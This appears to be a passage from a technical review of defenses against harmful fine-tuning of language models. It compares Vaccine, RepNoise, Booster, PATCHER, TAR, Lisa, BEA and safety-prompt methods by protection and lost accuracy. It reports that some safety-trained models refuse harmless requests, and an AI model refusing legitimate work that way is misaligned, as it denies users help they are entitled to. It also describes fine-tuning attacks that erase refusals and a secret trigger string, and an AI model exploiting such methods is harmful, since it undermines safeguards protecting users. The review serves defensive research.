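Liu and colleagues describe T-Vaccine as keeping accuracy at the same level, which is true relative to Vaccine, but T-Vaccine was 2.2 to 2.8 points less accurate than the undefended baseline at every harmful ratio. The loss varied by model. T-Vaccine lost 4.2 points of accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, where it lowered the harmful score from 68.3 to 25.6. It lost only 0.2 points on Qwen2-7B, whose harmful score was already 2.6 without a defense. A provider should test the undefended model first, because the defense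 may have little to prevent.

The measured protection is uncertain by several points. Liu and colleagues found harmful scores of 15.0, 19.8, 10.6 and 16.6 with $\rho$ set to 3, 4, 5 and 6, respectively. There is no obvious reason for a true effect to rise and fall like this, so much of the difference is probably variation between training runs.

Ordinary safety training worked far better in these experiments than in the original tests of Vaccine. After fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, the undefended Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 1.0, compared with 48.6 in the earlier work. Both groups used 2,000 refusals, but Liu and colleagues took theirs from an enriched version of the dataset. At a 10% harmful ratio, the undefended score was 30.9 instead of 55.2, a bigger improvement than Vaccine achieved at any strength, and accuracy was no lower. Other training settings also differed, and the advantage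 disappeared at a ratio of 20%. Still, a provider should improve its refusal data before accepting a loss of accuracy from a defense.

### RepNoise: removing information about harmful answers

Vaccine prepares the model for drift. RepNoise instead tries to remove the internal information from which a model could relearn harmful answers. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed it for models with published weights. Its loss has three parts:

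$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The middle term measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise at each layer. Minimizing it makes those representations resemble noise, so they carry less information about the text. The last term is the loss on harmful answers, which is subtracted so that training makes those answers less likely.

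The noise term appears to provide most of the protection. Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates and used a classifier to score its answers from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With only the first and last terms of the defense, the scores were 0.70 to 0.77, which is no protection. With all three terms, they were 0.12 to 0.13. Vaccine also failed to protect the model, with scores of 0.72 to 0.76.

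Rosati and colleagues treat the ability to learn harmless tasks as a separate requirement, which they call trainability, and report that RepNoise meets it. Liu and colleagues found a less favorable result when they tested RepNoise alongside Vaccine and T-Vaccine. On SST-2, its average accuracy was 93.4%, only 1 point below the baseline. The losses were larger on the other two tasks, shown here at a 10% harmful ratio:

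| Defense | AGNews: harmful score | AGNews: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: harmful score | GSM8K: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 34.1 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| Vaccine | 27.5 | 86.4 | 34.3 | 14.0 |
| RepNoise | 19.8 | 86.6 | 36.9 | 12.8 |
| T-Vaccine | 9.6 | 86.8 | 18.0 | 14.0 |

RepNoise lost 4.8 points on GSM8K, and Vaccine and T-Vaccine each lost 3.6. Fine-tuning raised the baseline's accuracy by at most 17.6 points, so RepNoise lost at least 27% of that gain and the other two at least 20%. If the test had 500 problems, as the original test of Vaccine did, 4.8 points is about two standard errors and 3.6 is about one and a half. The AGNews losses, between 2.4 and 2.8 points, are also hard to distinguish from chance individually. However, all six results are losses. T-Vaccine has the lowest harmful score on both tasks and loses no more accuracy than the others.

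RepNoise also protected the model much less in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Rosati and colleagues' original ones. When 40% of the SST-2 data was harmful, the model defended with RepNoise still had a harmful score of 63.3, whereas Rosati and colleagues had seen strong resistance even to training on nothing but harmful examples. The two groups defended different versions of Llama-2-7B and used different training settings. It is unclear which difference matters, but a provider cannot assume that the original result will carry over.

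*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggests that alignment-stage defenses give diminishing returns at high harmful ratios. In the original Vaccine results, the smallest improvement likewise came at the highest ratio. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Vaccine and T-Vaccine reduced the harmful score most at a ratio of 20%, and less at 40%. Harmful scores with both defenses rose steadily as the ratio increased from 5% to 40%, reaching 59.9 for Vaccine and 48.3 for T-Vaccine.

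### Booster: slowing down harmful learning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, focus on what a single step of harmful training does to the weights. Let $f(w)$ be the model's loss on refusals and $h(w)$ its loss on harmful answers. Booster minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - s\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

The second $h$ is the harmful loss after one simulated step of size $s$ on harmful data, so the bracket is the progress an attacker would make in that step. The defense strength $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that progress. Differentiating the bracket exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Booster omits them and uses the difference between the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. Computing these two gradients and the gradient for refusals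 takes three passes per training step.

There is some reason to expect hardened safety training to reduce task accuracy only slightly. Huang and colleagues found that training on harmful examples sharply lowered the loss on harmful data, whereas training on SST-2 alone raised it slightly. If useful and harmful data change the weights in such different ways, a defense might slow harmful learning without slowing useful learning.

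Booster reportedly lowers the average harmful score by up to 17.3 points compared with Vaccine and 20.1 compared with RepNoise, at the same level of task accuracy. This does not show that Booster works without reducing accuracy, because Vaccine and RepNoise may reduce it too.

Later tests of Booster differ on whether it raises or lowers task accuracy. In *Beyond Average Safety*, it scored far higher on GSM8K than a weak undefended baseline, and *Antibody* also reports accuracy gains with it. In experiments published with PATCHER, a newer defense, Booster lost 6.6 to 11.7 points on GSM8K.

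### A hybrid of Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine perturbs embeddings and Booster simulates changes to weights, so a provider could use both at once. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combine them as VaccineBooster. Each training step computes Booster's difference between harmful gradients, restores the original weights, computes Vaccine's gradient for refusals under perturbation, and adds the two. Each step takes about four passes, compared with one for ordinary safety training.

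Akram and colleagues did not measure task accuracy. They attacked Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 500 examples, all of them harmful, so the model had no user task to learn. They also had no undefended baseline, so we can't tell from their study whether the hybrid loses less accuracy than the defenses it combines at equal safety.

Its safety results are tentative too. On OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower scores are safer, the hybrid scored 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. But it refused only 20% of harmful prompts after the attack, while Booster alone refused 50%. The test used ten prompts and one run per setting. In a repeat run with identical settings, the hybrid refused 40%, so the difference from Booster could easily be due to chance.

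### PATCHER: simulating a longer attack

Booster simulates one step of harmful training, but a real attacker takes hundreds or thousands. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack. It first trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the real model to refuse both with and without that change:

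$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on refusals and $\gamma$, set to 0.5, is the weight on the attacked version. PATCHER keeps the same $\delta$ for 1,000 training steps, then simulates a new attack, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Reusing $\delta$ keeps the computation for the long attack manageable. The whole procedure took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, and a parallel version of it took 1.55 times as long. Booster took 3.32 times as long.

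The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B and full fine-tuning, which is harder to defend against than LoRA. The attack data were 200 harmful examples and 800 GSM8K problems. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, was 51.1% after ordinary safety training and 20.9% with PATCHER. Two older defenses did worse than ordinary safety training, with rates of 54.9% for Booster and 64.3% for Vaccine.

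PATCHER's measured benefit depends heavily on which language model is the judge. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max and count an attack as successful only if it received the most severe grade. When four other models graded the same comparison, attack success rates were 13.5% to 21.6% for the undefended model and 10.2% to 16.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER still had the lowest rate with every judge, but its advantage over the undefended model shrank from about 30 points to between 3 and 6. Vaccine and Booster did worse than the undefended model with every judge.

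The paper reports that PATCHER preserved GSM8K performance under full fine-tuning, at 29.6%, although it shows the baseline only in a graph. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.1 to 1, attack success fell and accuracy stayed stable, whereas with Vaccine a stronger perturbation steadily reduced accuracy. At $\gamma = 1$, however, the model trained with PATCHER sometimes wrote incoherent text after safety training.

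The researchers also fine-tuned models on Alpaca or a similar set of coding instructions, again with harmful examples, and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After Alpaca, PATCHER scored 41.9% and the undefended model 35.7%. After the coding data, PATCHER scored 29.8% and the undefended model 26.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, PATCHER beat the undefended model by 0.4 points after Alpaca and 3.5 points after the coding data. Booster scored below 15% on MMLU both times, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer.

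The paper's LoRA experiments give the clearest comparison of accuracy at equal safety. The table shows GSM8K accuracy and average attack success for rank-32 adapters at two learning rates.

| Defense | Lower rate: attack success (%) | Lower rate: accuracy (%) | Higher rate: attack success (%) | Higher rate: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 1.3 | 16.0 | 67.5 | 9.0 |
| Vaccine | 16.5 | 29.1 | 78.7 | 22.1 |
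| Booster | 0.4 | 8.0 | 62.7 | 2.4 |
| PATCHER | 0.7 | 16.6 | 61.0 | 19.1 |

At the lower learning rate, Booster, PATCHER and the undefended model were almost equally safe. Booster lost 8.0 points of accuracy, half of the undefended model's accuracy, while PATCHER lost none. At the higher rate, attacks succeeded about as often against Booster as against PATCHER, but PATCHER was 16.7 points more accurate. On this model and task, PATCHER therefore lost much less accuracy than Booster at similar safety. With rank-128 adapters, the order of the four models by accuracy was the same.

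The apparent gains over the undefended baseline are more doubtful. The baseline's accuracy dropped from 16.0% to 9.0% at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly. A better-tuned baseline might outperform PATCHER. The paper suggests that models hardened against small changes to their weights may learn too little from LoRA's limited updates. This could explain Booster's low accuracy. It does not explain why PATCHER scored well below the 29.6% it reached with full fine-tuning, because the undefended model was not hardened and still did no better than PATCHER with LoRA.

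Vaccine was the most accurate model in all four LoRA experiments, 11 to 15 points ahead of the baseline, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that it lost 3.6 points on GSM8K. The LoRA experiments used $\rho = 20$ for Vaccine, twice the largest value in the original experiments. Vaccine also had the highest attack success in all four, so these results are little evidence of how much accuracy it would lose at equal safety.

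## General ability lost before any user fine-tunes the model

In the PATCHER experiments, the model defended with Booster scored worse than guessing on MMLU, even after training on broad instruction data. Fine-tune accuracy may not reveal this damage because it measures one customer's model after training on one task, while an alignment-stage defense changes the model that every customer starts from.

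### Why an easy task can hide the damage

A pretrained model can already largely tell praise from complaint, so fine-tuning on a thousand labeled sentences from SST-2 mostly teaches it the answer format. This explains how the Vaccine-trained model could score below chance before fine-tuning and do well afterwards. The user's data can repair damage from the safety training if that damage affects the user's task. SST-2's film reviews contain no chemistry and hardly any multi-step reasoning, so training on them cannot restore those abilities.

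SST-2 accuracy barely changes even when a defense fails badly. Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama-2-7B at several strengths. Raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 100 increased the harmful score from 5.2 to 77.2, probably because the model could no longer learn the refusals properly, but accuracy only moved from 93.5% to 93.6%.

Their undefended baseline is an exception. It scored 93.1% when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but only 81.5% when all of it was clean. Huang and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training had overfitted, making the model refuse harmless requests too. Harmful examples would teach it to stop refusing, which fits the higher accuracy with contaminated data. Booster scored 92.9% with clean data, and this gap accounts for most of its reported average gain of 2.6 points. With 10% harmful data, the two models were only 0.1 points apart.

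On Llama-3-8B, *Jailbreak to Protect* reports substantially lower fine-tune accuracy for alignment-stage defenses than for its own method, which acts later, and attributes the gap partly to the hardened starting weights. But this comparison with rival methods doesn't measure what the model had lost before fine-tuning.

### TAR and its effect on general knowledge

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a defense for models with published weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to stop later fine-tuning from restoring it. They also made a version that protects refusals.

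Like PATCHER, TAR simulates a fine-tuning run inside the safety training. If $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated run that started from $\theta$, TAR minimizes

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term, averaged over several kinds of simulated run, is low if the model is still safe after the run. The second term is meant to preserve general ability. It is the ordinary next-word loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the model's internal states on that text. The defense strength $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ sets the balance between the two terms.

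For hazardous knowledge, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model to turn hazardous text into random internal states. This is the initial safeguard.
2. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps.
3. At intervals during that run, compute the gradient that would make the copy less certain of the next word in hazardous text.
4. Compute the gradient that preserves the original model's performance on harmless text.
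5. Update the original model with a weighted sum of the two gradients, then return to step 2. Do this 750 times.

TAR applies the copy's gradients directly to the original model, which avoids differentiating through all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, leaving out the subjects related to whatever they wanted the model to forget. The losses in this table are therefore side effects:

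| Knowledge removed | MMLU without defense (%) | MMLU with TAR (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 7.5 |

The average loss is 10.6 points. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the biology version lost about 30% of the undefended model's lead over guessing. Four simpler methods of removing the knowledge lowered the score by only 0.6 to 2.3 points, but fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge.

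The initial safeguard caused more of this damage than the simulated attacks did. For biology, the safeguard alone lowered MMLU by 7.6 points and the simulated attacks alone by 4.8, which together account for nearly all of the loss. Tamirisa and colleagues say TAR can start from many existing safeguards, so starting from one of the simpler methods might preserve more knowledge, although they report no such test.

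A weaker setting also preserves more general knowledge, but it protects less against fine-tuning attacks. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 raised the biology model's MMLU score by 7.8 points, from 54.7% to 62.5%. It also raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions after attacks by 4.7 points, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

The version that protects refusals scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded from 1 to 10, compared with 8.1 for the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues consider benign abilities largely preserved because the defended model outscores some fairly capable open models. But for a developer who already has the undefended model, the relevant comparison is with its score of 8.1.

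TAR models can still learn from fine-tuning. Training on economics texts raised the biology version's accuracy on two MMLU economics subjects from 59.7% to 64.7%, and the chemistry version's from 58.6% to 62.8%. Tamirisa and colleagues did not fine-tune an undefended model on the same texts, so it is unknown how much accuracy TAR took away. They also warn that a user with no harmful intent may get a model that performs poorly if the fine-tuning data include text from the restricted field. This would be a serious drawback for a biology company, for example, that wanted to adapt the biology version.

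### What TamperBench found

*TamperBench* is an independent measurement that covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. Five are defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their developers had published. The team also applied seven alignment-stage defenses to three 8-billion-parameter models, generally using the settings in the original papers.

The team measured general ability by the score on 560 MMLU-Pro questions across 14 subjects. Each question has ten options, so guessing gives about 10%. The standard error is about 2 points for a model that scores 45%. The team chose this test because its scores track those on other tests fairly well. When tampering reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases. That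 evidence comes from tampered models, and a defense might damage a different mix of abilities.

The published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45%, a difference of roughly ten standard errors. Some of the gap comes from answer format, because the TAR model wrote out an option instead of giving its letter in 22% of its responses. *TamperBench* attributes 8 points of the drop to this, although the score rose only from 18% to 24% when a language model graded the answers by their content. Either way, about 20 points of the loss come from wrong answers. This is more than the 12.6 points that Tamirisa and colleagues found on MMLU, perhaps because MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning.

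The other four published defenses all left the model with at least 40%. One of them, CRL, which trains the model to give harmful prompts similar internal representations, scored about the same as the undefended model. An alignment-stage defense therefore doesn't have to destroy general ability. But protection mostly failed under *TamperBench*'s strong tests, whether or not the defense had preserved general ability.

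Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, also found "severe capability collapse" in a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested it repeatedly during harmful fine-tuning, with 100 questions per benchmark, so their result does not isolate the loss before fine-tuning. The model averaged about 14% on general ability and about 8% on hazardous biology questions. Guessing would give about 25% on most of these questions, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Their safety measure is the error rate on the hazardous questions, so it counts invalid answers as safe.

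### T-Vaccine and CTRL on Llama models

The largest losses in *TamperBench* came from T-Vaccine and CTRL. CTRL rewrites training examples into more predictable text, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored between 38% and 46% on MMLU-Pro without a defense, and between 7% and 9% with either T-Vaccine or CTRL.

The team read the answers to find out why Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with T-Vaccine scored so low. The prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model usually copied one of them, stopped before giving an answer, or answered wrongly. Without the examples, it still scored only 7%, because it refused many harmless questions and got others wrong.

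Yet T-Vaccine had seemed to work well on its original task, classifying film reviews from SST-2. When the same team checked its implementation of T-Vaccine on Llama-2-7B, using SST-2 data that were 10% harmful, accuracy was 91.2%, compared with the 92.4% Liu and colleagues had reported. The base models differ, so we don't know whether the Llama-2 model had also lost general knowledge, or whether the damaged Llama-3 models could have learned SST-2. But a good SST-2 score after fine-tuning can't be taken as evidence that the starting model is intact.

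T-Vaccine's training makes such a loss plausible. By default, it makes 20 passes over 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers and, unlike TAR, has no term for preserving performance on harmless text. *TamperBench* suggests that T-Vaccine may not have been designed to perform well before fine-tuning, since Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy on the user's task. Weak performance before fine-tuning may be acceptable for a provider whose customers all train narrow classifiers, but not for one whose customers expect a general assistant with some added knowledge.

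Two other defenses show the same pattern. The SST-2 results below are for Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data, and the MMLU-Pro results are for Llama-3 models before any fine-tuning on user data. The TAR row is for a simplified version, from the code released with T-Vaccine, that simulates one training step instead of 64.

| Defense | SST-2 accuracy cost (points) | MMLU-Pro points lost | Model tested on MMLU-Pro |
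|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | −0.1 | 14 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| One-step TAR | 0.8 | 13 | Llama-3-8B |
| T-Vaccine | 2.6 | 29 to 39 | Both |

Losses in the SST-2 column are relative to a model that went through ordinary safety training, while those in the MMLU-Pro column are relative to the model as Meta released it. Some of the MMLU-Pro loss may therefore come from retraining the model on refusals, and not from the perturbations or simulated attacks that the defense adds. In *Beyond Average Safety*, ordinary safety training considerably reduced Qwen-3.5-4B's ability in mathematics.

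*TamperBench* tested whether CTRL's rewriting of the training data caused the collapse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mixture of data without the rewriting. That model also copied the worked examples, and without them it scored 3%, compared with 8% for the CTRL model. The rewriting was therefore not the main cause, and *TamperBench* suggests changing the data sources or training settings. It had already cut the training from the original 50 passes to 5, because 50 caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. *TamperBench* does not report a similar control for T-Vaccine.

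A provider deciding whether to harden an existing chat model needs to know the total loss of general ability relative to that model, since it could leave the model unchanged. To choose between ordinary safety training and a hardened version of it, the provider should run MMLU-Pro on a model trained each way.

### How much of the loss comes from default settings

*TamperBench* also searched for the Booster and one-step TAR settings that made each of three models safest after a weakened attack. In five of six cases, the models lost less general ability with these settings than with the defaults. The loss fell from 14 points to 8 for Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 13 to 7 for one-step TAR on Llama-3-8B.

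Each of these 6-point improvements is only about two standard errors on 560 questions, but chance is a less likely explanation because the cases agree. The search selected settings for safety alone, so the smaller loss of ability was a by-product. Shorter training may have contributed, since the search for Booster allowed only one or two passes over the data, while Huang and colleagues used 20.

Booster's default settings come from experiments with Llama-2-7B, in which Huang and colleagues measured the harmful score and fine-tune accuracy. Neither metric would have revealed a loss of general knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect the same settings to suit Llama-3. A loss measured at default settings may therefore be larger than the defense requires. Even after tuning, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 8 points, nearly a fifth of the original. Tuning that also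 took MMLU-Pro into account might reduce the loss further, though perhaps with less protection.

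## Adding safety examples and safety prompts

A provider that leaves its chat model unchanged before fine-tuning keeps the model's general ability, but has to protect the model's refusals while it learns the user's task. The simplest defense at this stage is to add harmful prompts with safe answers to the user's data, so that training also reinforces refusals.

### How many safety examples a model needs

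Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ be the average loss on the user's examples and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$ the average loss on the safety examples. Training on the mixture then amounts to minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the share of safety examples in the mixture. At a share of 10%, the safety loss has about a ninth of the weight of the task loss. Task accuracy can fall because the safety examples pull the weights in a direction that doesn't suit the task. It can also fall because they take up training steps that the user's examples would otherwise have had.

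In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, which had no safety training, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. As few as 100 safety examples made the model's answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 (2.5% to 5% of the number of Alpaca instructions) made them substantially less harmful. Later papers call this defense SafeInstr.

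Adding 2,000 safety examples hardly changed general ability. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks stayed within 0.4 points of the scores without safety examples, and the win rate on 300 AlpacaEval prompts rose from 30.2% to 33.0%, which is within the margin of error. The experiment didn't include a narrow user task, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a customer would lose on their own task.

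However, the model also started to refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of them. The researchers suspect the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A provider could add such prompts, paired with helpful answers.

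To penalize needless refusals, *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026), which schedules how much old data a model sees again during fine-tuning, uses a combined safety score:

$$S = \text{refusals of harmful prompts} - \gamma \times \text{refusals of harmless prompts}$$

Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and one model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and 5%. The first scores 65 and the second 80, although the first refuses more harmful prompts. The two rates should still appear separately, because the choice of $\gamma$ is a judgment about how bad a needless refusal is. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier defense that preserved task performance and reduced harmful compliance, but made over-refusal more common than ordinary fine-tuning did.

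### SafeInstr and BEA with about ten examples

Backdoor Enhanced Alignment (BEA) is meant to get more protection from each safety example. During training, the provider puts a secret string of random tokens before every safety example, so that the model learns to associate the string with safe answers. After training, the provider puts the same string before every request.

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared both defenses with their own. They trained two chat models on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, adding only about ten safety examples for each defense. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

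| Defense | Llama-2-7B: Rouge-1 (%) | Llama-2-7B: attack success (%) | Llama-3-8B: Rouge-1 (%) | Llama-3-8B: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0 | 3.0 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Undefended baseline | 50.7 | 45.5 | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| SafeInstr | 50.2 | 10.3 | 48.9 | 8.5 |
| BEA | 49.9 | 14.6 | 50.0 | 10.9 |

On Llama-2, SafeInstr lost about 3% of the gain from fine-tuning and BEA lost about 5%. The test set had only 200 conversations, so losses of less than a point are probably too small to distinguish from zero. On Llama-3, BEA scored slightly above the baseline. Both defenses prevented most of the rise in attack success.

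The same ten or so examples barely reduced attack success when Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Alpaca's roughly 50,000 harmless instructions. The attack success rate was 86.7% without a defense, 80.0% with SafeInstr and 83.3% with BEA. Ten examples in 50,000 is 0.02%, less than a hundredth of the share that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient. The result is therefore weak evidence about how SafeInstr performs with the recommended share of examples, but it shows that a provider can't use the same handful of examples for every customer. The attack success rates also overstate the danger, since GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the undefended model's answers at only 2.25 out of 5 on average.

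BEA looked better in its original tests. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with 11 safety examples, again with 100 harmful examples among 1,000 useful ones. On dialogue summaries, attack success was 72.0% without a defense, 22.6% with the safety examples alone and 10.6% with the secret string added, while Rouge-1 was 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46 respectively. On SQL queries, the same three setups gave attack success of 55.6%, 14.6% and 6.9%, and Rouge-1 of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91.

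BEA thus lost about 9% of the gain on summaries and 5% on SQL, though the first figure is rough because the scores have only two decimals. The secret string improved safety here, but SafeInstr was safer than BEA in tests by Hsu and colleagues. They used LoRA and took SafeInstr's examples from a different dataset, and either difference might explain the reversal.

BEA also depends on the provider being able to put the string before every request. When Wang and colleagues left it out after training on purely harmful data, attack success rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Someone who downloads the weights can omit the string. The default string has 150 tokens, which the model must process with every request.

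### Lisa: alternating between safety and the task

Lisa, short for lazy safety alignment, trains on safety data and user data in turn. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, first tried plain alternation and found that it protected poorly when safety data got only a small share of the steps. During each long run on user data, the weights drifted far from where the safety steps had left them. Lisa therefore penalizes drift within each phase. Let $\theta_{\text{task}}$ be the weights after the latest run on user data and $\theta_{\text{safety}}$ those after the latest run on safety data. Each run on safety data looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

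$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{task}}\|^2$$

and the run on user data that follows minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{safety}}\|^2$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty.

By default, each cycle trains the model for 100 steps on safety data and 900 on user data. The penalty pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous phase, so over many cycles they can still move far from the original model.

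On SST-2 with Llama-2-7B and 5,000 training examples, Lisa lowered the average harmful score from 48.3 to 39.6 and accuracy from 95.3% to 94.8%. The loss was much larger with less data. These results are for a harmful ratio of 10%:

| Training examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended accuracy (%) | 95.07 | 95.18 | 95.41 | 95.53 | 94.95 |
| Accuracy with Lisa (%) | 91.28 | 93.23 | 94.01 | 94.61 | 94.84 |
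| Accuracy cost (points) | 3.79 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Reduction in harmful score | 9.9 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 11.4 |

Every run made the same number of passes over the data, so training on 1,000 examples took a fifth as many steps as training on 5,000. A model held back by the penalty may need more steps to learn the task. If so, a customer with a small dataset could recover some accuracy by training for longer. That might also weaken the protection, since Lisa's harmful score rose from 34.8 to 40.2 as the dataset grew.

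Most of the protection comes from the penalty. Alternation alone lowered the average harmful score by only 2.2 points, with accuracy at 95.2%. The penalty without any safety data lowered it by 15.8 points, but accuracy fell to 87.0%. Combining the two lowered the harmful score by less than the penalty alone did, but recovered nearly all the accuracy. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 10 in the combined version reduced the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3 and accuracy from 95.4% to 94.5%, so the trade-off on SST-2 is mild.

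The loss was larger on GSM8K, where Lisa lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%, at least 19% of the gain from fine-tuning, while the harmful score fell from 52.3 to 36.8. The smaller OPT-2.7B dropped from 6.6% to 2.4%, losing most of its gain from fine-tuning. Mistral-7B improved from 24.3% to 28.0% with Lisa, but a version without any safety training reached 34.6% on the same data. Ordinary safety training had apparently made the task harder for Mistral to learn, and Lisa partly reversed that effect.

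Lisa also had mixed effects on Mistral's other tasks. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on SST-2 and fell by 2.3 on AGNews, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 4.3. Lisa therefore loses little or no accuracy on film reviews when there is plenty of data, but this result doesn't hold in general.

### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

A provider can also add a safety prompt to each request. This is a paragraph telling the model to be helpful but safe, and many chat models come with a recommended one. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the prompt protects best if the provider leaves it out during fine-tuning and adds it only when people use the model. They call this Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST).

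They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with three random seeds and measured safety on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests from categories where fine-tuned models often comply.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
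| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Plain | With safety prompt (PTST) | 30.0 | 1.1 |

Compared with plain prompts throughout, PTST reduces accuracy by 3.4 points. The share of gain lost is

$$\frac{33.4 - 30.0}{33.4 - 20.3} \approx 26\%$$

This share depends on the prompt used for the starting score. A provider that always deploys the safety prompt starts from 6.5% and could reach 33.5% by training with the prompt too. Compared with that, PTST loses 3.5 points, or 13% of the gain. The loss in points is almost the same in both comparisons, so it is the better figure to quote here.

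Training with the safety prompt gave the least safe model in the table, although it is the natural choice for a developer who wants training and use to match. Perhaps the model learns to answer every request that arrives in the training format, and an unfamiliar safety prompt makes it less likely to do so. Lyu and colleagues say that the mechanism is not yet well understood. They also tested stopping training early, but PTST gave a better balance between accuracy and safety.

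The wording of the safety prompt matters too. Self-Reminder, which puts a safety reminder before and after the request, gave 31.3% accuracy and 0.2% attack success when used only in testing. It did better than the standard Llama prompt on both measures and lost 16% of the gain. A developer can try several prompts without retraining the model.

PTST reduced accuracy less in the other experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.7% on GSM8K with plain prompts and 72.4% with PTST, while attack success fell from 22.8% to 4.5%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on OpenOrca, a broad instruction dataset, PTST changed scores on two sets of science questions by less than half a point. Attack success fell from 36.3% to 2.5%, although this was a single run.

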